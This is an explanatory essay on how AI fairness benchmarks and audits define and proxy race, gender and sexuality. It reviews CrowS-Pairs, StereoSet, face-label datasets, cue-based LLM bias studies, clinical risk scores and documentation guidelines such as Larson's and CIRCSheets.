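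Some objections to swapping pronouns are sound. One paper pointed out that changing the pronouns in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth produces an error, and this is true when the sentence is about the British monarch. Devinney and colleagues reply that it isn't true of everyone named Elizabeth, and mention the character who becomes a king in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films.

Better definitions of groups would not fix other faults. Calado discusses research in which embeddings gave more negative scores to names that were rare in the training text, often those of minorities. Treating these scores as evidence of hostility confuses being rarely mentioned with being disliked. Calado blames "binary thinking", which reduces every kind of bias to a single present-or-absent measure. A simpler explanation, that nobody had controlled for how often each name appeared, also fits this example.

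### CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark still in use

In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia and colleagues present 1,508 pairs of sentences written by American crowdworkers. One sentence in each pair is about a group that has historically been disadvantaged in the United States, and the other is a copy about "a contrasting advantaged group". Only the words that identify the group should change. If s is the group word in the more stereotypical sentence, a is the group word in the other, and r is the rest of the sentence, a language model's score is:

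score = 100 × (number of pairs with P(r | s) > P(r | a)) / (number of pairs)

An unbiased model is supposed to score 50.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, to detect bias, but warns that a model can pass both and still be biased. A survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), calls the benchmark's carefully matched pairs a major strength and lists its short, isolated sentences as a limitation.

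Some pairs contrast mismatched groups. Hobbs found this example: "Then they disobeyed god by being lesbians / white and beginning to kiss." The writer needed an advantaged group to contrast with lesbians and chose white people, as if all advantaged groups were interchangeable. A model can rate the first version as more likely just because the second makes little sense, and this still counts as prejudice against lesbians.

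A few such pairs can shift a score. If 20 of 100 pairs about sexual orientation have a nonsensical alternative, an unprejudiced model might choose the "stereotypical" sentence in 40 of the 80 sound pairs and 18 of the 20 faulty ones. It would score 58, and a reader would conclude that it was biased.

Hobbs sees the pair as evidence that American culture treats whiteness and heterosexuality as overlapping forms of privilege. One sentence by one crowdworker is weak evidence for that, but Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, searched CrowS-Pairs for similar swaps and found "poor" changed to "white" 18 times, "Jew" to "white" 12 times and "mentally ill" to "white" seven times. Many crowdworkers evidently used "white" to stand for any advantaged group.

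Nangia and colleagues hired only workers with a record of accepted work and had five other workers check every pair. The checkers still let these pairs through, perhaps because they had no rule that both words must come from the same category. With a written list of sexual orientations, a short program could have rejected "white". The list and the program would each have been much less useful alone.

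Other pairs in CrowS-Pairs went wrong for different reasons.

| Words that change | Rest of the sentence | Unstated assumption | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor / rich | Vince had very little money | Linking poverty with lack of money is a prejudice | Checking that both versions make sense |
| wheelchair / wheelbarrow | It got stuck in gravel | A wheelbarrow can stand for people without disabilities | Checking that both words identify a group |
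| Julius / Tom | He was the first prisoner to see his new cell | The two names signal different races | Stating the proxy and testing the names |
| Scottish / American | Johnny expected the horse to win | Scottish horses stand for a disadvantaged group | Defining "disadvantaged group" |

The names show most clearly why documentation is needed. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked how people perceived the names in their résumé experiment, but nobody had done the same for the names Julius and Tom.

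The benchmark also can't record overlap between categories. Nangia and colleagues gave each pair a single tag because allowing several "dramatically lowers the reliability of the tags". A pair about Black lesbians therefore counts toward the score for race or the score for sexual orientation, but not both.

### How many tests have faults

Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender. The last two test whether software links pronouns to stereotypical occupations. Four of the researchers read tests independently and merged their notes into a list of faults. They then labeled random samples of 100 tests from the larger datasets and all 120 in Winogender. Because the samples were random, the results estimate how common the faults are in these four benchmarks.

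| Benchmark | Pairs | No fault found | No fault, or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within one sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between two sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include bad grammar, missing words and changing two things at once. The last column therefore shows roughly what ordinary editing could achieve. Repairing every basic error in CrowS-Pairs would raise the share of sound pairs from 3% to only 7%.

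The test behind the paper's title contains both kinds of fault. It gives a model the sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon" and measures which of two sentences about an exchange student the model rates as more likely to come next. StereoSet files this test under race. An editor would have caught the misspelling and the lack of connection between salmon and exchange students, but calling "Norwegian" a race is an error of definition. That error is systematic, since most of StereoSet's tests for racial stereotypes use the names of countries. A "racial bias" score on StereoSet therefore mainly measures how a model responds to nationalities.

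Defining social categories would have prevented only some of these faults. An in-house editor counted each type of fault in the same samples. In about 100 CrowS-Pairs tests, he found 33 that did not contrast a stereotype with anything less stereotypical and 30 in unnatural English. Only eight compared unrelated groups or attributes, and seven used a name or other signal in place of a group. The benchmark's makers needed a clear account of what a stereotype is even more than they needed one of race or sexuality. Blodgett and colleagues wanted to know whether each benchmark had such an account, and they do not insist on a particular one.

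These judgments also vary widely between readers. The researchers found faults in about 50 of Winogender's 120 tests, whereas the editor's counts for that benchmark add up to seven. His list left out a few types of fault, and Blodgett and colleagues think he probably missed some faults, but the difference is large. The very low figures for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are therefore uncertain, though the examples leave little doubt that both have serious problems.

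### Race and gender labels on photographs

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) identified 92 image databases mentioned in 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. They read each database's documentation to find out where its categories came from and how annotators had applied them.

In 33 of the databases, every image had a label for gender, race or both. All 33 had gender labels, but only four included an explanation of where the gender categories came from or how annotators had assigned them. Of the 15 with race labels, six included such an explanation for race. Scheuerman and colleagues accepted almost any explanation, such as a statement that crowdworkers had looked at the pictures. Many of the same databases had detailed documentation of lighting and camera angles.

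PubFig, a database of public figures, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no label for women in general. A researcher comparing error rates by gender could count everyone without the "male" label as a woman, or count only those labeled "attractive woman", which would exclude women whom the annotators did not find attractive. Someone who had written down the purpose of the gender label would surely have added "woman". Three crowdworkers had to agree on each label, so the labels were probably consistent, but "attractive woman" still did not measure gender. Requiring agreement may also have removed the faces that people found hard to classify, which would make software look more accurate than it is.

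Checking labels can hide a problem with the categories. The MORPH team, whose dataset uses photographs from public records, found 33 people whose recorded race differed between images. The team gave each person the race that appeared on at least half of their images, or the one team members agreed on by eye, or "Other" if they couldn't decide. Giving each person a single race made the labels look more reliable than the records were. So few people would barely change an error rate, but "Other" now included people whose race the team couldn't decide, and they don't form a social group outside the database.

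The racial categories varied a great deal. The Radboud Faces Database had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The 1997 American standards would count everyone in it as white. A year after Scheuerman and colleagues' study, *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reported that a standard set of racial categories was emerging in computer vision. Shared category names make datasets easier to combine, but the results are comparable only if annotators put similar faces under each name.

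Two databases came with explanations of where their race and gender labels came from and how the annotation was done. One was the set of parliamentarians' portraits that Buolamwini and Gebru grouped by skin type. Three annotators labeled the faces, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru labeled gender as male or female, based on names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and appearance, because the systems they were testing used those two categories. This explanation lets critics of the binary see exactly how it came about.

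The other was IBM's Diversity in Faces, which states that its two gender categories correspond to biological sex and acknowledges that gender can also be psychological or social. But the labels came from software and crowdworkers who saw only photographs, which show hair, makeup and face shape more directly than sex. Stating the definition did not prevent this mismatch between the concept and the labels, but it let anyone who read the documentation find it.

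## Experiments that change the definition or the proxy

To learn how far a fault in a benchmark moves the scores, researchers have to change the categories or the proxy, keep everything else as similar as they can, and run the study again. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) for the proxies that signal a user's race or gender to a language model. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

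The requests came from about 14,400 questions on health, salaries and the law. In one, a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The models had to answer yes or no, or name a salary. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender, so they could count any difference between groups as bias.

The models answered each question on its own and then with a cue, which is a proxy placed in the prompt. There were four kinds:

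- **Name:** a short note before the question gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Label:** the note describes the user, for example as a Black male.
- **Dialogue history:** the question follows an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.
- **Dialect:** the question is in African-American English. A native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected two.

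Dialect signals only race, and the study has no white counterpart for it. Tonneau and colleagues compared the dialect version with the original question in standard English.

### Whether different cues do the same thing

If every cue signalled race and nothing else, all four should change a model's answers in roughly the same way. To check, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue c moved the answer to each question i:

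d(i, c) = average answer to question i with cue c − average answer to question i with no cue

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between two cues' shifts across all the questions. The correlation is 1 if plotting one cue's shifts against the other's gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the shifts have no linear relationship.

| Shifts compared (race) | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
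| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialogue history and other kinds | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds | 0.49 |

So the kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the group it was supposed to signal did. Researchers who test names and researchers who test dialect may both write "Black users", but they are measuring rather different things.

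The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that the models treat Black and white users alike, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. If a model recommended $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation could still be 1. The format of the cue probably also raises the correlation. Black and white names appear in identical notes, so a model that reacts to the presence of a note will shift its answers in the same way for both. This would explain why the three lists of names moved the answers almost identically despite having few names in common.

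*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, compared six cues on seven models and found correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. These are not directly comparable with the 0.66, because Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. The following invented example shows how much this matters, using figures for how often a model tells the user to see a doctor.

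| Symptom | No cue | Name | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sunburn | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Sore throat | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Weight loss | 60% | 58% | 64% |
| Chest pain | 90% | 86% | 88% |

The answers under the two cues have a correlation of 0.99, because chest pain is more alarming than sunburn no matter who is asking. Weeber and colleagues used a rank correlation, which would be exactly 1 here. The shifts are +4, +2, −2 and −4 points for the name and +2, −4, +4 and −2 for the label, and their correlation is 0. The shifts are the better measure of whether two cues can stand in for each other.

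Weeber and colleagues also found that highly correlated cues can support different conclusions about bias. They looked for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons for each cue. When the user's name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation), only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference between groups. That number rose to nine with real conversation histories, and to 20 when users stated their age, gender or race in their own message.

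### When the direction of bias changes

Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine comparisons, each repeated for every cue. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave differences in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, for instance, the Black-to-white ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024. Depending on the cue, Black users were about 4% less likely or 2% more likely than white users to be told that someone had broken the law.

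Eight of the nine racial comparisons reversed direction depending on the cue, but with millions of prompts, even tiny differences are statistically significant. GPT-5.2's salary advice counts as a reversal because its ratios run from 0.999 to 1.018. On a salary of $90,000, that ranges from $90 less for Black users to $1,620 more. Only GPT-5.2's legal advice had cues that departed from equality by more than 2% in both directions. In most of the other comparisons, one cue showed a noticeable difference and another showed almost none.

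Tonneau and colleagues also found that an audit using a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the difference wrong, which is slightly too strong, because their count includes cases where the single cue shows a difference and the majority show none. Those cases still matter to an auditor, because they mean the choice of cue can determine whether an audit finds a difference.

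### What else a cue conveys

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that some cues signal a group much more strongly than others. They gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or white, with "unknown" as a third option. When the user was explicitly labeled as Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99% of the time and OLMo 65%. When the cue was dialect, Llama guessed "Black" for 14.5% of the prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. For those two models, the rate ranged from about 5% to 36% with names, depending on the list, and stayed below 2% with dialogue histories. A small gap between Black and white users in a dialogue-history test may therefore mean only that the model rarely inferred the users' race.

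The second explanation is that cues carry other information. Adding a dialogue history raised the reading level of the prompt by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by more than half a grade. The clearest evidence that this other information matters comes from OLMo. It never guessed that a user who wrote in African-American English was Black, yet switching from standard English to the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model can evidently treat speakers of a dialect differently without identifying their race when asked.

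Tonneau and colleagues used regressions to compare these influences. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed that a user was Black than when it guessed white, whereas the race the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only about $240. But the regressions for Llama explained less than 5% of the variation in its answers. Tonneau and colleagues cite later work that also found that the topic of the earlier conversation was an important influence.

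Names carry information about class as well as race, as researchers who run résumé experiments have long recognised. Imagine an employer who pays no attention to race but calls back 12% of applicants who seem middle-class and 8% of those who seem working-class. Suppose that three-quarters of the white names in an experiment sound middle-class to this employer, but only a quarter of the Black names do. The callback rates will be:

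- white names: 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 8% = 11%
- Black names: 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 8% = 9%

The experiment shows a gap of two percentage points by race, all of it due to class. Someone who follows Sen and Wasow in counting socioeconomic status as an element of race could call this racial discrimination. Someone who treats class as separate would say the experiment was confounded and repeat it with names that sound equally middle-class. They disagree about the definition, but both would need to know how employers perceive the names.

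Tonneau and colleagues used names that can suggest more than race and gender. They kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each group, which favours distinctive names over common ones. One list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older generation. The white men's names include Shlomo and Yitzchok, and the Black men's names include Mamadou and Ibrahima. A model that reacts to those names could be reacting to religion or to a family's country of origin.

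Some groups have no distinctive names. To test how models treat nonbinary users, Weeber and colleagues picked names that don't clearly belong to men or women. They recognised that a person with such a name need not be nonbinary, so they called the group "unisex" in the name tests. Nonbinary users got significantly different answers from men, women or both on six of the eight tasks, mostly when a label stated their gender. Neither of the two name cues produced a significant difference. A study that included three genders but signalled them only by name would meet the objection to binary categories and still miss these differences.

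Labels have a different weakness, because they also announce that gender or race is relevant. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take a user's statement of identity as a request for a tailored answer. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested something similar by drawing attention to gender without saying anything about the user. They asked six models what word came to mind for physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, then asked what "gendered pronoun" came to mind, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

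difference = ½ × Σ |P₁(pronoun) − P₂(pronoun)|

If "he" falls from 70% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the difference is 0.4. Across this and other changes of wording, the difference averaged about 0.5 for most of the models. Evaluation-style wording tended to raise "they" and lower "he". When Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier bias studies, the measured bias often shifted and sometimes reversed. They counted the same pronouns throughout, so researchers who agree on what gender is and how to measure it can still get different results if they word their prompts differently.

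### Changing the list of categories

All the experiments with cues varied the proxy. Medical data offer a good test of the categories themselves, because a hospital may record both a broad racial group and a more specific one for the same patient. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used records of 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. The records listed patients' self-reported race using 26 specific groups within four broad ones. "Asian", for example, contained Chinese, Indian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, and patients who said only that they were Asian.

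Movva and colleagues tested five risk scores. Two were existing formulas based on age and vital signs, and they trained the other three on the hospital's records. The scores predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days. For each outcome, they measured performance in four ways, including the rates of false positives and false negatives. For the three scores they had trained, they then compared two quantities:

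- variation between broad groups: the standard deviation of the four broad groups' results
- variation within broad groups: the standard deviation of the specific groups' results inside each broad group, averaged over the four

The variation within broad groups was larger than the variation between them in nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some it was more than twice as large. Brazilian patients, who fall under "White" in the records, had significantly worse predictions than white patients as a whole for all three outcomes. An audit that compared only white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients would not have shown this difference.

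Small groups produce noisy estimates, which could make the variation within broad groups look too large. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to roughly the size of the specific ones, and the same nine combinations came out ahead. But their average gives each specific group equal weight, so the 820 Brazilian patients count as much as the 117,403 who said only that they were white. The broad figure is probably close to right for that majority, so the finding is better evidence of how different some groups are than of how many patients the broad categories misrepresent. It also comes from one hospital, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

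This is still the cleanest evidence that the list of categories matters, because the patients, the predictions and the use of self-report stayed the same and only the categories' level of detail changed. The invented example of regrouping defendants made the same kind of change, but here the data are real.

An experiment with the COMPAS records appears to show the same thing but is harder to interpret. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a phrase such as "white and non-white" can describe very different sets of people, and proposes a form called CIRCSheets for documenting choices about racial categories. To show the effect, Mickel trained six classifiers to predict reoffending, each on a different selection of racial groups and none with race as an input. The table gives their false positive rates for Black and white defendants, with the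 gap calculated from Mickel's figures.

| Defendants in the training data | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39.7% | 15.2% | 24.5 points |
| Black and white | 41.0% | 15.6% | 25.4 points |
| Black, Hispanic and "other" | 41.3% | 16.5% | 24.8 points |
| Black and Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 24.7 points |
| White, Hispanic and "other" | 35.1% | 14.4% | 20.7 points |
| White and Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 22.5 points |

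The gap ranges from 20.7 to 25.4 points, but the training data changed along with the grouping. Mickel tested every classifier on the same recorded groups. The two classifiers trained without any Black defendants have the smallest gaps, and the gap varies by less than one point among the other four. The experiment shows that excluding a group from the training data can change a classifier's errors, but not what would happen if someone kept the same predictions and redefined "Black" or "white".

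Mickel's table also gives no measure of uncertainty. Its percentages are consistent with a test set containing 305 Black and 243 white defendants who did not reoffend, which would give each gap a standard error of about 3.6 points. The drop from 24.5 to 20.7 points would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged 14 fewer Black defendants and two fewer white ones. Comparing classifiers on the same people removes some of the noise, but a different random split of the records into training and test data might change how the classifiers rank. Some figures for smaller groups are even less certain. The fall in the Hispanic false positive rate from 22.8% to 15.8% probably means that four fewer people out of 57 were wrongly flagged.

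### Identical labels on different faces

Two datasets can use the same list of categories but differ in who is placed in each one. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu examined four photo datasets that researchers use to test face software for bias. All four sort faces into Black, white, Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each dataset to reproduce its racial labels, then tested it on faces from the other three.

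| Training dataset | Accuracy on its own faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

A classifier trained on BFW's labels disagreed with FairFace's labels on more than a third of the faces. Random guessing among four categories would be right about 25% of the time, so the two datasets' labels still overlap considerably.

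Khan and Fu measured agreement among the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement averaged 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for white. Software that seems equally accurate for white and Black faces on one dataset may not seem so on another, because the label "white" covers different faces in each.

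The disagreement may arise because the annotators applied different rules to similar faces, or because each dataset contains faces unlike those in the others. To distinguish these explanations, Khan and Fu split every dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, the classifiers trained on parts of one dataset agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, although each had only a third as much data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. The evidence is suggestive, but parts of one dataset also share sources and kinds of faces, so classifiers trained on them will tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar faces. A more direct test would have the annotators of all four datasets label the same photographs.

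Khan and Fu also collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Filipinos (0.47) and Sardinians (0.49). The classifiers also agreed more about Gambians (0.89) than about Ethiopians (0.58). Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the differences are large. Khan and Fu think the datasets contain a narrow stereotype of what a Black person looks like, perhaps because many of the photographs come from the United States, where most Black people have West or Central African ancestry. The high agreement about Black faces may therefore occur because the datasets leave out many Black people.

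### A theory that changed the tests

In all these studies, researchers varied a category, a proxy or the data. The 2025 audit by Hafner and colleagues shows how a stated theory can change what researchers test. Many efforts to reduce gender bias in language models focus on whether a model links "he" or "she" to certain occupations. A model could pass such a test while treating "nonbinary" as a meaningless word, because the test never includes it.

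Hafner and colleagues drew three requirements from Butler's theory. A model should distinguish gender from sex, have a usable representation of every gender term, and not attach harmful stereotypes to any of them. They designed a test for each requirement. The first, which used sentences about testosterone and other sex characteristics, produced the finding about larger models described earlier.

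The second test compared the probability of each gender term with that of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". One model, T5-3B, consistently rated every gender term except "a man" and "a woman" as less likely to complete a sentence about a person than the typical unrelated noun. Mixtral, a much larger model, did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". These words are rare in ordinary text, which probably explains much of the result, but software that rates them as less likely than unrelated nouns may work badly for the people they describe.

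In the third test, Hafner and colleagues measured how much more likely a model was to complete a sentence such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with each of 110 illnesses than the same sentence about a man. Across the models, terms for transgender and nonbinary people raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. The researchers did not compare the probabilities with medical statistics, so they can't say which associations are false. They worry that a model used in medicine could attribute a transgender patient's physical symptoms to mental illness.

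Butler's theory led Hafner and colleagues to look for this last problem, but someone who rejects the theory could still accept the finding and be troubled by it. A person who thinks that being a woman is a matter of sex has no reason to want a medical program to overlook a transgender patient's pneumonia. Hafner and colleagues didn't compare their audit with one designed under a different theory, so it illustrates what a definition can contribute but doesn't measure the definition's effect.

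### Why a written definition would not be enough

These studies support three different claims, and each problem needs its own repair.

| Finding | Clearest evidence | What a repair would require |
|---|---|---|
| The list of categories matters | Risk scores varied more within broad racial groups than between them | Records that distinguish the smaller groups |
| The proxy matters | Names, labels, dialogue histories and dialect gave different estimates of bias | Tests with several proxies and separate results for each |
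| Proxies carry other information | Dialect changed OLMo's answers although it never guessed that the users were Black | Checks on what else each proxy conveys, such as class or reading level |

A written definition could help with all three, but none of these experiments compared otherwise identical studies with and without one. They changed the categories, proxies, training data or tests, which can show that those choices affect a result but not that describing them would improve it.

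The study by Tonneau and colleagues counts somewhat against that idea. They define race and gender as social constructs with several meanings, and they study prompts with features that someone may perceive as signs that the user is Black or white, male or female. All four cues fit that description, yet they produced conflicting results. With a narrower definition, readers would have known which result to use. The dialect test is relevant to claims about people who write in African-American English, and the label test is relevant to claims about users whose profile states their race. The conflict would then partly disappear, because the cues would be used to study different questions, but class would still affect how a model responds to a name.

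In other cases, better documentation can't supply the missing information. If a hospital recorded only "Asian", describing the diversity of Asian patients will not reveal which of them were Korean. Defining "non-white" would not change the errors of a classifier trained without any Black defendants' records. If all four teams behind the face datasets had defined "Black" as having ancestors from sub-Saharan Africa, their annotators would still have been working from photographs, which don't show ancestry, and the datasets would still have had few Ethiopian faces.

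An experiment could test the effect of a written definition by giving the same photographs to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, with only one group receiving a definition of each category and a rule for difficult cases. If the definition works, the annotators who have it should agree with each other more often. To find out whether it also makes the labels more accurate, researchers would need to ask the people in the photographs how they describe themselves or how strangers usually see them, depending on which the label is defined to record.

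## How to document definitions in a paper, dataset or literature survey

A researcher can usually document a social category in one paragraph, and several published guidelines help with what to put in it. For gender, Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, proposed four. (This is Brian Larson, not the ProPublica journalist Jeff Larson.)

1. Make the theory of gender explicit.
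2. Use gender as a variable only if the research question needs it.
3. Explain how people or texts got their gender labels.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have in stating their gender.

Larson doesn't recommend any one theory. He thinks even the folk model may suit a study of how people's language relates to their own ideas about gender, and performativity may suit a study of how transgender communities resist the folk model. The first guideline takes less work than it might seem to, because a researcher can read some earlier research and quote a definition from it, or just answer the question "What does 'gender' measure?"

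The second guideline is meant for people who add a gender question to a survey out of habit and later wonder whether women answered differently. One reviewer worried that this guideline would discourage researchers from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that checking for gender bias requires gender as a variable, and that anyone who expects to run such a check should follow the other guidelines from the start.

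The third guideline is the most detailed. What a researcher should report depends on where the labels came from.

| Source of the gender labels | What to report |
|---|---|
| Someone else's dataset | Whatever is known about how its makers assigned gender, with any gaps listed as a limitation |
| Profiles on a website | The options users had, how many users answered, and why some answers may be false |
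| People who read texts or profiles | Their full instructions and how often they agreed |
| A program | Its code |
| Answers that the researcher grouped | Which answers went into which group |

Larson questions the rule that Rao and colleagues used in 2010 to label Twitter users by gender. They wanted to predict gender from users' posts, and to find users whose gender was known, they started from sources such as sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women or men. Larson objects that they assigned gender based on what people wrote and followed, then predicted it from what people wrote. A program trained on such data may learn to recognise sorority members rather than women in general. Critics can raise this objection only because Rao and colleagues stated their rule.

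In a study of his own, Larson gave participants a text box for their gender and received eight different answers. He grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as Gender F, and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. The artificial names remind readers that he made the groups. He concedes that the result is still a gender binary like the folk model's, but readers can see how he arrived at it.

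A text box is one way to follow the fourth guideline, but the researcher then has to group the answers. Offering only two options instead excludes some people, adding a third called "other" may insult them, and a long list may reveal that the study is about gender. Larson doesn't think any format solves all these problems, so he asks researchers to explain how they dealt with them.

Devinney and colleagues extend the first guideline to all research on gender bias in language technology. They also want researchers to explain how their methods follow from their theory, and describe how this helped in one of their own projects. They had planned to study how news articles describe women, men, and people who are neither. When they checked the data against their definition of gender, they found that the third category consisted mainly of groups that included both women and men. They then collected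 more text from a source that mentioned enough nonbinary people. This is only one project, but it shows how a definition can help researchers find problems while they can still fix the data.

### A checklist for sexuality

Hobbs ends his survey with a checklist for researchers who study bias related to sexuality:

- State the theory of sexuality, including why the study includes some identities and excludes others.
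- Avoid treating queer people as a single group, consider people who belong to several categories at once, and say exactly whom a biased system harms.
- Consult relevant research from other fields, community members and others with a stake in the work throughout the project.

The first item goes further than Larson's first guideline, because a researcher can have a clear theory of sexuality and still leave bisexual people out of a word list without explanation. Hobbs accepts a combined "LGBTQ+" result in some studies, especially if sexuality is one of many categories. But if researchers tested each identity separately, he wants them to report separate results. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts by lesbians and 4% of those by asexual people. With equal numbers of posts, the combined rate is 17%, which is far from the rate for either group.

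The second item can be hard to follow in a small study. Five sexual identities and four racial groups make 20 combinations, so 1,000 posts would average only 50 per combination. The researcher can report the number of posts for each combination and say that the numbers are too small for comparisons.

### CIRCSheets and the COMPAS records

For race, Mickel offers a longer form. CIRCSheets has 25 questions in five parts, which someone can answer for a dataset or a model.

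| Part | Questions | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 9 | Why use these racial categories? |
| Racialisation | 5 | Who decides what race a person is? |
| Cultural context | 3 | Will people use the data in another culture? |
| Multiracial and panethnic people | 4 | Can a person have more than one category? |
| The makers' knowledge and position | 4 | How well do the makers know the culture the data come from? |

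A panethnic group includes people from several ethnic groups and sometimes several races. Latinos are an example, and a form that lists "Latino" as a race can hide the difference between Black and white Latinos.

The part on cultural context covers an easy mistake to make when reusing data. Mickel imagines a dataset whose makers followed Australian usage and labeled Aboriginal people as Black, but did not say so. An American team could then use it to test software for Black Americans without realizing that the label refers to a different group.

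Mickel completed the form for the COMPAS records. The records give each defendant one of six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American or Other. They treat Hispanic as a race, so a Black Hispanic defendant could be listed as either African-American or Hispanic. In more than half of the 25 answers, Mickel reports that information is missing or unclear. Nobody has documented who decided each defendant's race, why the county used these categories, or how it classified people with parents of different races.

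The completed form also shows how easily facts and guesses can get mixed up. Mickel writes in one answer that it is unclear whether people could select several races, but answers "No" in another. The records show only that each person ended up with one category. A defendant may have named two races to a clerk who wrote down one. Mickel also writes that the categories seem to come from the US census, although they don't match the federal standards of the time. Anyone filling in such a form for old data should mark each answer as documented, inferred or unknown.

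A form with many unknowns is still useful because an auditor can see from it which claims to avoid, such as any claim about how the defendants would describe themselves.

Mickel checked the form by discussing it with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, but doesn't report testing it with people who make datasets. The form also has no question about which claims the categories are meant to support. Researchers should add one, since the same column can suit one claim and not another.

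Datasheets and data statements are older than CIRCSheets and cover more ground in less detail. A datasheet describes how a dataset's makers produced it, and a data statement describes the people behind a collection of language data. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, data statements should include the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and similar facts about the annotators. Someone could fill in the race field with "70% white, 30% Black" without explaining who assigned those categories. Mickel argues that earlier frameworks, including both of these, leave out racialisation. CIRCSheets can fill that gap but does not replace the rest of a datasheet.

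### Guidance from medicine

Medical researchers have more detailed guidance on race in the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treat race as a social construct but want researchers to keep collecting data on it, partly to track inequalities in health. They recommend that every grant application and paper that uses race or ethnicity include an operational definition, even if the data came from someone else. Researchers should also report:

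- which categories they used and why, including which version of the federal categories
- whether people identified themselves or someone else classified them
- when the data were collected
- which groups they merged or relabeled
- whether they estimated any missing values, and how
- any bias that these choices may have caused

Most of this would work equally well for an AI dataset. The version and date matter more now that American agencies are using two official schemes.

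American funders often require researchers to use the federal categories to report whom they recruited, but the National Academies point out that this doesn't oblige anyone to analyse the results by those categories. The Academies advise against relying only on self-identification with the federal categories. They prefer several measures, such as self-identified race and the race that others perceive, and a stated reason if a study uses only one. Larson likewise qualifies his "gold standard" of self-identification, noting that a researcher who studies whether a teacher treats girls and boys differently may need to know which gender the teacher thinks each student is.

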